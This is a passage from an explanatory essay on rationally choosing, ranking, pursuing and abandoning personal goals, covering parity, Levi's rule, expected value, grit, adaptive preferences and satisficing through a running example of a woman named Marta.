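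Ruth Chang accepts the premises but thinks such goals can still be compared, through a relation she calls being on a par. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly better Mozart would not obviously surpass Michelangelo. She then imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and supposes that he improves by small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that one small improvement in a single respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, Mozart can be compared with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be related in a fourth way, which is parity.

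The weak point is the claim about small steps. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, so similar reasoning would show that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang argues that her case is different, but people who deny parity can say that comparison fails gradually over part of the series.

John Broome took the blurring to be the whole explanation in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997). "Better than" may be vague, as "bald" is. If so, it is neither true nor false that the novel is better than the cello, and premise 1, which denies that it is better, is too strong. A discount of £60 shifts the comparison slightly but leaves it inside the blurred region, whereas a free cello and a year of free lessons might move it out of that region.

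Others, including Donald Regan, have argued that one goal is always better or the two are equal, and that people just fail to see which. On this view, Marta has mistaken "I can't tell" for "neither is better". That is plausible for the cello, which she has never played, but less so when someone has all the relevant information. In Chang's example, a person has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She finds that neither tastes better to her, and that this would still be true if the coffee were slightly more fragrant. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing.

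### Whether there is an answer to find

Marta needs to know whether she can't rank the novel and the cello because she knows too little about them, since she might be able to learn more. She can leave the choice between Chang and Broome open, because on either view more facts about the two goals may not produce a ranking.

The discount gives her a little evidence. If she had definite estimates of how good each goal would be and they were exactly equal, taking £60 off the cello would make it the better choice. This is true even if she is uncertain, as long as she has definite probabilities, because the discount would raise the cello's expected value. If £60 makes no difference, she has no such estimates. But that could be because there is nothing to estimate, or because she knows too little to estimate it.

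She learns more by imagining the facts she lacks. Suppose she can think of three yes-or-no questions that bear on the comparison: whether she has an ear for music, whether she would finish the novel, and whether the Thursday players are good company. The answers can combine in eight ways. She can spend five minutes on each combination, or 40 minutes in all, asking which goal she would put first. If she can never say, learning the facts probably won't give her a ranking, and she can skip the trial lessons. If she would have a clear preference in some cases, she knows which questions to investigate.

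This test can fail because Marta may be wrong about what she would prefer, or may not have thought of the fact that matters. A limited agent can show that a comparison has an answer by finding it, but repeated failure to find one only makes it more likely that there is none. Marta can also try to avoid the comparison by specifying the two goals so that they no longer compete. If that fails too, she has to choose while the conflict remains.

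### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi thought that someone with an unresolved conflict of values should not pretend to have resolved it by picking one set of weights. His "On Indeterminate Probabilities", printed in the same double issue as Jeffrey's paper, is about people who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. He later applied a similar approach to values, notably in *Hard Choices* (1986). On this approach, an agent keeps an option if it is best under at least one weighting of her values that she has not ruled out, and rejects it otherwise.

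Suppose Marta has room for one more goal and cares about achievement and company, but cannot say how much each matters. She scores the novel (A) at 9 for achievement and 2 for company, coaching (B) at 2 and 9, and Portuguese (C) at 5 and 5. Let w be the weight of achievement, from 0 to 1, and 1 − w the weight of company.

| Weight of achievement (w) | A: 2 + 7w | B: 9 − 7w | C |
|---|---|---|---|
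| 0 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 7.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 7.25 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

A is best when w is above 0.5, and B is best when w is below it. At 0.5 they tie at 5.5, and at any other w the better of the two scores more than that. C always scores 5, so it is never best and Levi's rule excludes it.

Comparing the goals in pairs would not have revealed this. Neither A nor B beats C on both values, so a rule that rejected only options beaten on every value would keep all three. C beats A when w is below 3/7, and beats B when w is above 4/7. But no weighting meets both conditions, so Marta can tell, without deciding how much company matters, that she could do better than Portuguese.

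The weighted sum rejects the one goal that offers a reasonable amount of both achievement and company. If Marta values a balance between them for its own sake, she should add balance as a third value, because the sum leaves it out. The result also depends on her scale. Suppose the first few points of achievement or company matter much more to her than later ones, so that the square roots of her scores represent her values better. With equal weights, A and B now score about 2.21 and C about 2.24, so the rule would keep C. Since Marta made up her scores in five minutes, she should give up Portuguese only if the result holds under reasonable changes to them.

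The rule can keep or eliminate an option depending on what else the agent has thought of. If coaching had never occurred to Marta, Portuguese would be the best of the remaining two for any w below 3/7, and she would keep it. Adding coaching eliminates Portuguese, although nothing about it has changed. An agent who considers only a few of her possible goals may therefore keep one she would have rejected after a wider search.

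The rule still leaves her with the novel and coaching. If she could rule out some weightings, for example by deciding that achievement matters more than company, only the novel would remain. Levi also allows an agent to use a secondary standard then, such as how badly each option could turn out. A dull season of football would be over by May, but she might spend two years on a novel and then abandon it. She could choose coaching on that basis without claiming it is the better goal.

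### Picking, and the risk of a sure loss

If no secondary standard helps, Marta can pick. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). We choose an option when we take it because we have a reason to prefer it, and we pick one when we are indifferent between the options. A shopper who takes one of many identical tins of soup from a shelf is picking, because she has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take that one rather than another. If she tossed a coin, she would still have to pick which tin went with heads.

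Picking between goals is less comfortable than picking between tins. The shopper loses nothing by leaving the others behind, but if Marta takes up coaching she gives up the novel, and nothing in the football makes up for exactly that. Regret would not show that she picked badly, since she would have had something to regret either way. An economist who inferred from her pick that she preferred coaching would be wrong, though she may come to prefer it later, since rankings can shift after a choice.

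Repeated picking can also leave an agent worse off by her own standards. Suppose that in September Marta has a place in the cello class at a £60 discount. In October someone offers to exchange it for a place in a Portuguese class. She has no ranking of the two, so she accepts. In November she can exchange that for a place in the cello class at full price, and again she has no ranking, so she accepts. She is back in the cello class but has lost the £60 discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses many problems of this form, in which each choice seems fine but the series serves the agent badly.

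Marta's preferences don't force her to make either exchange, although some philosophers conclude from cases like hers that a rational agent must have a complete ranking. Someone with the cycle described earlier, by contrast, prefers the novel to the cello, Portuguese to the novel and the cello to Portuguese. She would pay £5 for each exchange and return to the cello £15 poorer, having done what she preferred at every step. To stop, she would have to refuse an exchange that she wanted. In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) says that the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou accepts this consequence. Andreou holds that disorderly preferences can be rationally permissible, and that rationality may require people to choose against them when following them would be self-defeating.

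Marta only has a gap in her ranking, so she can protect herself with less effort. While the gap remains, she can refuse any exchange that would leave her with something worse than an option she has already given up. In November she would compare the full-price cello class with the discounted one she had in September, and keep her place in the Portuguese class. She would need only a note in her diary to remember the earlier option, which would take much less time than completing her ranking. She should drop the policy if the gap closes. If she has learned from a month of Portuguese that she would much rather play the cello, she has a reason to go back and pay the full price.

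## Goals beyond the agent's reach

So far Marta has mostly compared her goals as if she would achieve whichever she chose. But she may never finish the novel, and if she does, she may not find a publisher. She needs to know whether these risks are a reason to rank the novel lower.

Poor prospects could count against a goal in three ways. Perhaps nobody can rationally pursue a goal that she believes to be impossible. Perhaps an agent should rank a goal lower if she is unlikely to achieve it. Or perhaps a low chance of success makes the goal itself worth less to her. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone can accept that a low chance of success lowers a goal's rank and still think the goal is worth just as much.

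The claim about impossibility is the easiest to defend, because pursuing a goal involves looking for ways to achieve it, and someone certain that nothing would work has nothing to look for. But this rules out very few goals. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) hold that a person can sincerely commit to a goal she expects to miss, as long as she believes success is possible.

Pursuing an impossible goal is irrational only if the agent believes it is impossible. For centuries mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this can't be done. Those who had tried before him weren't irrational, because they had no way of knowing it was impossible, but someone who understood the proof and kept trying would be.

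A person can also have a reason to aim at something she can't reach. Marta will never speak Portuguese like a native of Lisbon, but she may learn more if she aims at that than if she aims only to get by. Her actual goal is then to speak as well as she can, which she can achieve.

### Odds, value and cost

Suppose Marta defines success for three of her goals as publishing the novel, holding a conversation in Portuguese, and running ten kilometres without stopping. She scores how much each success would be worth to her (v), estimates her chance of achieving it (p), and counts one point against the goal for each hour a week it takes (c). The expected value of pursuing a goal is p·v − c.

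| | Value of success | Chance | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Portuguese | 55 | 0.6 | 6 | 27 |
| Running | 40 | 0.95 | 4 | 34 |

The novel comes first and running last if Marta ranks her goals by value alone, but the order reverses if she ranks them by expected value. The novel would come first by expected value if 100p − 10 were more than 34, where p is her chance of publishing it. She therefore only has to judge whether p is above 44 per cent, not estimate it precisely.

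The formula leaves out anything Marta would get from the attempt itself, such as the worthwhile activity that Frankfurt thought a final end provides. If the writing were worth 25 points to her even without a publisher, the novel would score 35 and move to the top, provided she got nothing comparable from the running. Long odds therefore matter less for goals that are rewarding to pursue. A keen chess player loses little by aiming at a title she will probably never win, but few people would study for an accountancy exam just for pleasure.

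Expected value also treats a 20 per cent chance of 100 points as equal to a certain 20 points. Lara Buchak defends a theory of rational choice that lets an agent care about risk itself, and a cautious agent following it might rank the novel even lower.

None of this changes the 100 in the first row. If Marta's chance of publication fell to 10 per cent, the novel's expected value would drop to zero, but a published novel would be worth as much to her as before. If she also cut that value to 50 because publication had become so unlikely, she would be counting the odds twice. Suppose an editor then read a chapter and asked for the rest, raising her chance to 60 per cent. The novel ought to score 50 and come first, but with the reduced value it would score 20, behind both Portuguese and running, and she would turn down her best option.

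Difficulty can also raise a goal's value, as it does for Schmidtz's builders of model ships. A mountain that anyone could climb would attract fewer climbers. For such goals, whatever lowers p may also raise v.

A more serious complication is that the chance of achieving one goal depends on which others the agent pursues. The novel and Portuguese fit into Marta's 20 hours, but both need a fresh mind in the evening. If pursuing them together cut her chances to 10 and 40 per cent, the pair would score 0 + 16 = 16, less than Portuguese alone. Running might help her sleep and so improve her chances with the novel. For a set of goals S, she would need

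V(S) = Σ [p(g given S)·v(g) − c(g)],

where the sum covers every goal g in the set. Even this assumes that the values of her successes simply add up. Each of her five goals belongs to 16 different sets, so she would need 80 probabilities instead of five. With ten goals she would need 5,120, and at a minute each, estimating them would take over 85 hours. In practice she should estimate odds only for the few sets she is seriously considering. She can also begin with facts that could rule a goal out altogether, such as whether anyone within travelling distance teaches the cello.

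### A formal notion of reach

A goal may be out of reach because nobody could achieve it, or because this agent isn't good enough. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a definition that separates the two. They study agents in a simple environment with a finite number of states, where each action has some probability of leading from one state to another. An agent's policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on a goal and the history so far.

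The simplest goals in this setting are states for the agent to bring about, immediately or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to deal with a broken machine. It can repair the machine through a long series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Either counts as success, and the depth of the whole goal is that of the longer alternative.

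Two numbers describe the agent's competence: a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible policy succeeds.

The failure rate measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy in its environment. If that policy would get Marta's novel published 30 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of one third has at least a 20 per cent chance. It will usually fail, mostly because the goal is hard for anyone. If no policy could succeed, every agent meets the condition, however incompetent. Richens and colleagues call an agent that meets the condition "bounded" because there is a limit on how badly it does, not because it is short of time or memory.

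They prove that such competence requires knowledge of the environment. If P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, then for n greater than 1 it is possible to work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. The proof uses goals of the form "achieve this or that", where the agent cannot do both. A competent agent's choice shows which alternative is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices make it possible to estimate the probabilities. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about them from even the best possible policy for such goals.

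They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains information about which goals are within reach, but not that the agent uses this information to plan or could report it. The estimates are also worst for rare events. For a transition with a true probability of one in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 1,001 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so even a very competent agent could be unable to distinguish an unlikely goal from an impossible one.

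The paper's environments are also more forgiving than human life. The agent observes everything and can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake closes off a state for good. People can lose options permanently when they miss deadlines, grow old or run out of money.

The theorem also does not address which goals an agent should have. The goals are inputs to the policy, and the definition requires the agent to be good at achieving whatever goal it receives. The maintenance robot chooses between repairing the machine and fetching the engineer only by comparing which is more likely to work, because the two count equally as success. Marta and the double who reverses all her preferences could have the same failure rate and maximum depth, and agree about every probability, but still rank their goals in opposite orders.

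### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the story as a model for a common kind of change in preference. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms or changes it in response to what she can get.

In the usual reading of the fable, the fox has never tasted the grapes and forms a false belief about them, a belief that even Hume would criticize. In a more puzzling reading, the fox knows exactly how the grapes taste and stops liking grapes of that kind. Morton and Paul describe a doctoral student who comes to doubt the value of scholarship after harsh comments on her work, although she has learned only about her own prospects.

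Elster located the fault in how the preference changes. The fox's preference shifts without his noticing, because it is painful to want what he can't have. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person deliberately sets out to want what is possible for her. But someone whose preferences shift in the fox's way will find it hard to detect the change, so Marta would do better to ask whether she would still want a goal if it were within reach. Suppose that after several rejections she decides that novels are self-indulgent. If she would still be delighted to hear from a publisher tomorrow, she hasn't stopped valuing publication, and she should leave its value at 100 and let the poor odds lower its rank. She can also settle for a more attainable goal, as people do when they can't find a flat they like, without pretending that the one she gave up was worse than it was.

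If the offer would not interest her, her preference really has changed, and the question is whether she should trust the new one. Donald Bruckner argues that she often can. He points out that people's preferences are generally sensitive to their past choices, and thinks we should presume that adaptive preferences are rational too. He distinguishes good ones from bad by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. A former dancer with a ruined knee may come to prefer teaching, know that the injury started this change, and still be glad she changed.

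This seems right about the dancer. Her preference has no worse an origin than Kate's love of surgery, which also grew after Kate had chosen her career. But the test depends on the quality of the reflection. Bruckner concedes that people can reflectively endorse irrational preferences, including cyclical ones, and that requiring full information about the alternatives would be too demanding. The pressure that shaped the preference may also shape the reflection. A week after her last rejection, Marta would probably endorse almost any thought that made it hurt less, so she should reflect again in the spring.

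Another worry concerns people who want very little. Someone who never wants anything difficult will seldom be frustrated, and may sincerely approve of her modest goals while her talents go to waste. Bruckner resists the idea that her talents determine what is worth wanting. Her approval will not satisfy a critic who thinks some lives are better than others, whatever the people living them prefer. Morton and Paul leave room for adaptation under oppression, where someone may have good reason to stop wanting what others will never let her have.

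### Bad news after a commitment

An agent can keep her values fixed and still give up too soon. Suppose Marta starts with an even chance of publication, so that the novel scores 40 and comes first. She sends her opening chapters to literary agents. She assumes that each of them would reject a publishable book 80 per cent of the time and an unpublishable one 98 per cent of the time, and that a publishable book will find a publisher eventually if she perseveres. After two rejections, her chance is

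0.5 × 0.8² / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.98²) ≈ 0.40.

The novel now scores 30 and running scores 34, so by expected value she should stop writing and take up running. But the first two agents would both reject 64 per cent of publishable books, so anyone who followed this rule would abandon most of the books that could have succeeded.

Morton and Paul think this is a general problem. Someone who is ready to quit whenever another option looks more promising will rarely complete anything long and difficult, unless she is lucky enough to meet no obstacles. They argue that grit, the ability to persevere at such things, is more than willpower, because people often quit after losing confidence that further effort will be enough, not because they have given in to temptation.

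Refusing to reconsider is a flawed remedy, because quitting is often the right thing to do, and a writer who won't look at her rejection letters can't learn from them. Berislav Marušić suggests instead that a person who has sincerely resolved to do something that is up to her should believe she will do it, regardless of the statistics. Morton and Paul reply that in most cases that call for grit, the person doesn't know whether success is up to her. For example, Marta can't make anyone publish her work, even if she keeps writing.

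Their own proposal concerns how much evidence it takes to change a person's mind. Before a student has chosen a subject, one disastrous grade in English may be enough for her to rule it out. Once she has committed to physics, she should need much more than one bad exam to conclude that she isn't good enough. She still takes the exam into account by studying differently and remembering the result, and if bad results keep coming, her confidence will at some point drop sharply.

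Morton and Paul answer the charge that this is wishful thinking by arguing that evidence about distant goals often permits more than one reasonable conclusion. If Marta had assumed, for example, that literary agents reject 95 per cent of publishable books rather than 80 per cent, the novel would have dropped below running in her ranking after eight rejections instead of two. She has no evidence that settles which assumption is right. In such cases, Morton and Paul think a committed person may require more evidence before she loses confidence, because this protects her from premature despair. The usefulness of perseverance can influence how much evidence she requires, but it is not evidence that she will succeed.

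A patient standard of evidence has limits. If an adult has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes, resolving to become a world-class runner doesn't make that goal credible, because the resolution doesn't weaken the overwhelming evidence she already has against it. A patient standard also makes a person slower to respond to good news, but this does less harm, since she only needs enough optimism to keep going and overconfidence can be harmful too.

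*Grit* also argues that the right amount of patience depends on how bad failure would be. A student with wealthy parents can stay in a course he may fail, but a poor student who does the same could lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to respond quickly to signs of trouble. Programmes that teach every child to persevere could therefore harm some of them. Psychologists disagree about how well grit scores predict success.

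*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this account has trouble reconciling how a person deliberates before she commits herself with how she deliberates afterwards. Suppose Marta commits herself to the novel on New Year's Day. A rejection that arrived on 31 December keeps its full weight, while an identical one on 2 January barely moves her. It is hard to see how she could explain the difference, since nothing about the novel changed between the two dates. She could say that she now has more to lose by giving up over a false alarm. That explains why she should be slow to quit, but less clearly why she should be slow to change her estimate.

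Marta might avoid the difficulty by setting her standard before she begins. She could decide in December that fewer than eight rejections would tell her little, and apply that standard to every letter. This would also spare her from recalculating her chances after each one.

### What happens to people who give up

Psychologists have studied whether people are better off for giving up goals they can't achieve. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues (2003) report three studies of 115 undergraduates, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. They distinguished disengagement (withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal) from reengagement (finding and pursuing other goals). Participants rated statements such as "It's easy for me to reduce my effort toward the goal". The undergraduates were given one situation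 close to Marta's, in which they needed all their time and energy for the most important things and had to drop other important goals.

Students who found it easier to disengage reported less stress, fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems and more sense of control over their lives. The same was true of students who readily took up new goals, and only they reported more purpose in life. Together the two tendencies accounted for 11 to 23 per cent of the differences among students on these measures, beyond what gender and race explained. These results come from a single questionnaire, so they can't show that letting go made anyone feel better. The general tendency to disengage was only weakly correlated (0.25) with how easily students said they had given up particular goals.

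Later research has found weaker effects. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies. The table gives the average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Stress, depression and other distress | Wellbeing | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.12 | no clear link | −0.13 |
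| Reengagement | −0.21 | 0.26 | no clear link |

A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in distress between people. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, because most studies measured everything at once, their results varied widely, and journals may have published favourable results more often. When they looked only at experiments and studies that followed people over time, disengagement still went with slightly less distress, and reengagement with more wellbeing (0.29). In *Individual differences in goal adjustment*, by contrast, people who disengaged more readily reported less positive emotion and lower self-esteem, but this study also measured everything at once, so it can't show which came first.

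The meta-analysis somewhat supports the idea that discouragement leads people to quit. Negative feedback about whether a goal suited them correlated with disengagement at 0.45, but that figure comes from only three results.

These studies mostly concern goals that people already regard as out of reach. They don't establish whether Marta's novel is one of them, and feeling better after dropping a goal doesn't show that it was right to drop it. They do suggest that she will be better off if she has something else to turn to. So if one of the two or three goals she has time for is unlikely to succeed, she has a reason to work out which goal comes next, even though it seemed earlier that she could leave the goals at the bottom of her list unranked.

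## Searching among goals when search is costly

Marta's five goals are only the ones she happened to think of. She has never considered bell-ringing or beekeeping, and one of them might suit her better than anything on her list. To find out, she would have to go to open days and taster classes, which would take some of the same 20 hours a week, so she needs a way to decide when to stop looking.

In 1955, Simon simplified this problem by having the agent sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, rather than place each on a long scale of value. Someone selling a house might count $15,000 as an acceptable price and refuse anything less. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level. A seller who takes the first offer that reaches it is satisficing.

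One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that she may never face that choice, because offers often come one at a time and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. He also suggested that beyond a certain point extra money might matter so little to her that two values are a fair approximation to her preferences. That will be false of many sellers, so the first reply is safer.

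Two-valued pay-offs also reduce the information an agent has to gather. She can pick out some outcomes that would clearly satisfy her, look for an option that leads to one of them, and investigate only the facts that bear on that option. Chess players do something similar when they aim for a clearly won position and then check how the opponent could prevent it. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and needed to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10²⁴ possible variations in each. The method does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, but it spares the agent from estimating what it would take to gather more information.

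### Two rules for stopping

Optimisers can stop searching early too. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes them from satisficers by their reasons for stopping. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. A simple optimiser looks at every meal, or as many as she has time for, and takes the best. A subtler optimiser also counts the cost of looking, and stops when

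p·g − c < 0,

where p is the chance that more searching will turn up something better, g is how much better it would be, and c is what the search would cost.

Running is Marta's best option so far, at 34 points by her estimates of value, chance and cost. Suppose an open day would give her a 0.2 chance of finding a goal worth 49 points, a gain of 15, and would take up time worth 4 points to her. The expected gain is 0.2 × 15 = 3, and 3 − 4 = −1, so she should stop searching. For the same gain and time, she should go only if her chance of finding something better were above 4/15, about 27 per cent. The formula has to use the gain of 15 rather than 49 because she can still take up running if she finds nothing better at the open day. If she used 49, she would get 0.2 × 49 − 4 = 5.8 and keep searching when she shouldn't.

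A satisficer doesn't need these figures. Marta could decide she wants something that gets her out of the house twice a week and that she would still enjoy in February. If running meets both conditions, she can stop searching without knowing how likely she is to enjoy bell-ringing or how much better it might be.

Schmidtz therefore denies that satisficing is just optimising with search costs included. The two rules may lead someone to stop at the same moment, but for different reasons and on different information. People often lack the information that the optimiser's rule requires, and it may not be worth getting. To find the exact point at which looking for a better toothpaste stops being worthwhile, a shopper would first have to learn how likely she was to find one, which would take more trouble than better toothpaste is worth. Satisficing still requires Marta to choose an aspiration level,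 and the same difficulty may arise there.

### Aspiration levels that move

An agent can set a separate aspiration level for each thing she cares about, which Simon later thought more realistic than a single level for overall value. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe a house buyer who might have one level for price, another for floor size and another for location. She doesn't have to work out how many square metres make up for a longer journey to work, so she can satisfice even if these things have no common measure.

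Marta can try this with the goals she scored earlier for achievement and company: the novel (9 and 2), coaching (2 and 9) and Portuguese (5 and 5).

| Achievement required | Company required | Goals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | none |
| 6 | 2 | novel |
| 2 | 6 | coaching |
| 5 | 5 | Portuguese |

If Marta starts by requiring 6 for both achievement and company, no goal passes and she has to lower her standards. She will end up with the novel if she lowers the standard for company, coaching if she lowers the one for achievement, and Portuguese, which Levi's rule excluded, if she lowers both a little. Separate standards therefore save her from weighing achievement against company at the start, but the order in which she lowers them largely settles how she trades one for the other, and if she lowers them without thinking, she makes that trade-off by accident.

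When no goal passes, Marta doesn't have to lower an aspiration level right away. *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* studies two competing sellers who state how much profit they want. In this 2011 experiment, a seller whose plans cannot deliver that profit must change their sales choice, their belief about the competitor, or their aspiration level. Marta could likewise look for another goal, or check whether novelists have as little company as she supposes.

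Experience can raise or lower an aspiration level. Schmidtz imagines looking for a satisfactory house in an unfamiliar neighbourhood and finding one within five minutes. He might buy it, or conclude that he had been too pessimistic and look for something better. In another case, he plans to spend a month finding the best house he can, but after two disappointing weeks he gladly takes the next decent one he sees. Both changes seem reasonable because he has learned something about what is available. Schmidtz finds it harder to explain why people who reach higher goals should also raise their idea of what is satisfactory, since this can leave them unable to appreciate how well their lives are going.

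The economists Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann first published a formal theory of such adjustments in 1962. In *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Selten (1996) presents it as a general model of limited agents who do not optimise. An agent can have several goal variables, each with its own aspiration level. These variables can include risk and the resources the agent uses in deciding. Marta could, for example, require at least an even chance of having something to show for her efforts by Christmas, and treat that as another aspiration level to meet or lower.

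Experiments give the theory some support. Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2008), in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, studied which variables people chose as goals and what levels they aimed for. Participants mostly changed their aspiration levels as the theory predicts. Those with at least median success changed their goal variables less often than the others, and persistence with the same goals was strongly associated with success. But this doesn't show that persistence caused the success, since people who are doing well have less reason to change their goals.

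Artinger and colleagues conclude from more than 60 years of research that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when an agent knows all the options, all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Satisficing can do better than more complex methods when the agent cannot list what might happen, or when there are too many options to work through. Savage said that expected utility theory should not be applied to planning a picnic, because things may happen that nobody could foresee. Marta can foresee even less about two years of writing a novel, so satisficing is a reasonable method for her to consider, though this doesn't show that her particular aspiration levels are good.

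### One goal and a whole life

Slote observed that someone who always tries to get the most out of a situation takes pains and suffers anxieties that a more casual person avoids. Schmidtz agrees, but thinks this counts only against optimising one part of life at a time. His example is a man who wants a promotion, and so cares about his appearance and wants better clothes. The man seeks a local optimum if he tries to have the best possible wardrobe, and a global optimum if he tries to make his life as a whole go as well as possible. The best possible wardrobe might take so many evenings and so much money that his life would go worse.

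People therefore limit their narrower pursuits for the sake of wider ones. A house-hunter decides how long to look and how much to spend, and knocks only on doors with a "for sale" sign outside. Besides limiting the time she puts into the search, she can set an aspiration level, which limits how good a result she insists on. The two limits work well together. If Marta gave herself all of September to look for new goals but had no aspiration level, she would keep visiting open days even after finding a choir she loved in the first week. With an aspiration level, she could stop looking and spend the remaining weeks singing.

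Searching can also delay the benefits of a goal, because some of them come only after a person stops searching. Schmidtz points out that someone who moves house every month always pays the costs of moving and never gets to enjoy living anywhere. Similarly, if the first month of a hobby is the worst and Marta took up a new hobby every month, she would have twelve unpleasant first months a year and never reach the point where she could play with other people.

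Schmidtz suggests some rough guidance on how to search:

- The more definite an agent's idea of what she wants, the more reason she has to stop at the first thing that fits it. Jay Rosenberg, for example, listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one with at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had exactly 85 per cent, so he bought it.
- If her idea is vague, she usually does better to set a time limit and take what she likes best within it.
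- If she knows her options well, she has more reason to look for the best of them.
- The less she cares about the difference between satisfactory and best, the more reason she has to satisfice.

This guidance suggests that satisficing suits the choice of means better than the choice of final goals. Marta knows what she wants from a cello teacher, and finding the best one in town matters little, so she can take the first who will do. But she has only a vague idea of what would make a goal worth ten hours a week for several years, and a great deal depends on her choice. She would probably do better to search for a month and then take the best goal she has found.

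Schmidtz also distinguishes satisficing from having modest wants. Someone who intends to become a millionaire by thirty and stop there is a satisficer with immodest wants. Someone else might search hard for the best possible life and find that it requires little. Modest wants can still help a satisficer, since someone content with an ordinary income will find it easier to stop chasing a larger one and spend time with her children.

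### Taking less on purpose

Michael Slote's *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) made a stronger claim for satisficing, that a person can act rationally without choosing what is best for her, even when nobody else's good is at stake. Slote imagined a man who is moving away and wants a good price for his house. When a satisfactory offer arrives, he accepts it at once, though he could wait a few days for a higher one without risk or loss. He accepts because he is moderate in what he wants, not because he is anxious about the sale or keen to get it over with.

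Schmidtz suspects this man seems sensible only because we are thinking of real sales, in which anyone who refuses a good offer may lose it. If so, Slote can't remove that risk from the story and still rely on our reaction to it. Schmidtz then removes the waiting as well. Suppose two firm offers arrive together, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, and the seller considers both satisfactory but prefers the larger. He can't justify taking the smaller one by saying it is good enough, because the larger one is too, and whatever makes him prefer the larger one is also a reason to take it.

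Slote answers that rational people don't always need a reason for taking one option rather than another. A woman may take a blouse from her wardrobe without being able to say why she chose it over similar ones, and nobody would call her irrational. Schmidtz accepts this but thinks it shows less than Slote needs. If she is late for a train, she has a good reason to choose on impulse instead of comparing her blouses, but that doesn't give her a reason to take one she has already recognised as worse.

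Schmidtz seems right, because it is hard to describe a seller who recognises that one offer is clearly better, all things considered, and still has adequate reason to take the other. Slote could say that an extra $10,000 means nothing to a moderate man, but then the seller doesn't prefer the larger offer and isn't knowingly taking the worse one. If the seller instead values moderation for its own sake, which Schmidtz allows, the smaller offer may be the better one in his own view.

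Marta can therefore justify leaving bell-ringing unexplored if a goal she already knows about is good enough. But if she has compared running with the novel and found the novel clearly better, even after accounting for the time and effort it would take and her chances of success, she can't justify choosing running because it is good enough. Satisficing helps her decide when to stop looking for more goals, but she still has to rank the ones she knows about.

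### When there is no best option

Looking for the best option makes sense only if there is one. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when we should drink it (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). In Schmidtz's version the owner is immortal. Whichever day he drinks the wine, he would have done better to wait one more day, so no day is best. But if he follows that reasoning every day, he will never drink it.

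Schmidtz's solution is for the owner to set a deadline, such as New Year's Eve, and drink the wine then. He can't justify choosing that day over 1 January, but he can justify choosing some day, because otherwise he would wait for ever. *Optimization and Beyond* states the common view of rational choice as a conditional, that agents ought to choose the best option when a best option is defined. The condition isn't met here, because no day is the best one to drink the wine.

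Marta is mortal, so she can't postpone her novel forever. But another month of preparation might always seem likely to improve the book, and she can't tell when preparing stops being worthwhile. She can prepare until Easter and then start writing without believing that Easter is the best time to start.

An agent may also lack a best option when it has the kind of unresolved conflict of values that Levi described. Schmidtz's example is a man torn between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. He can still reject any option that serves neither the cause nor his family, and he can eventually reject further hesitation for the same reason.

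### Improving a plan piece by piece

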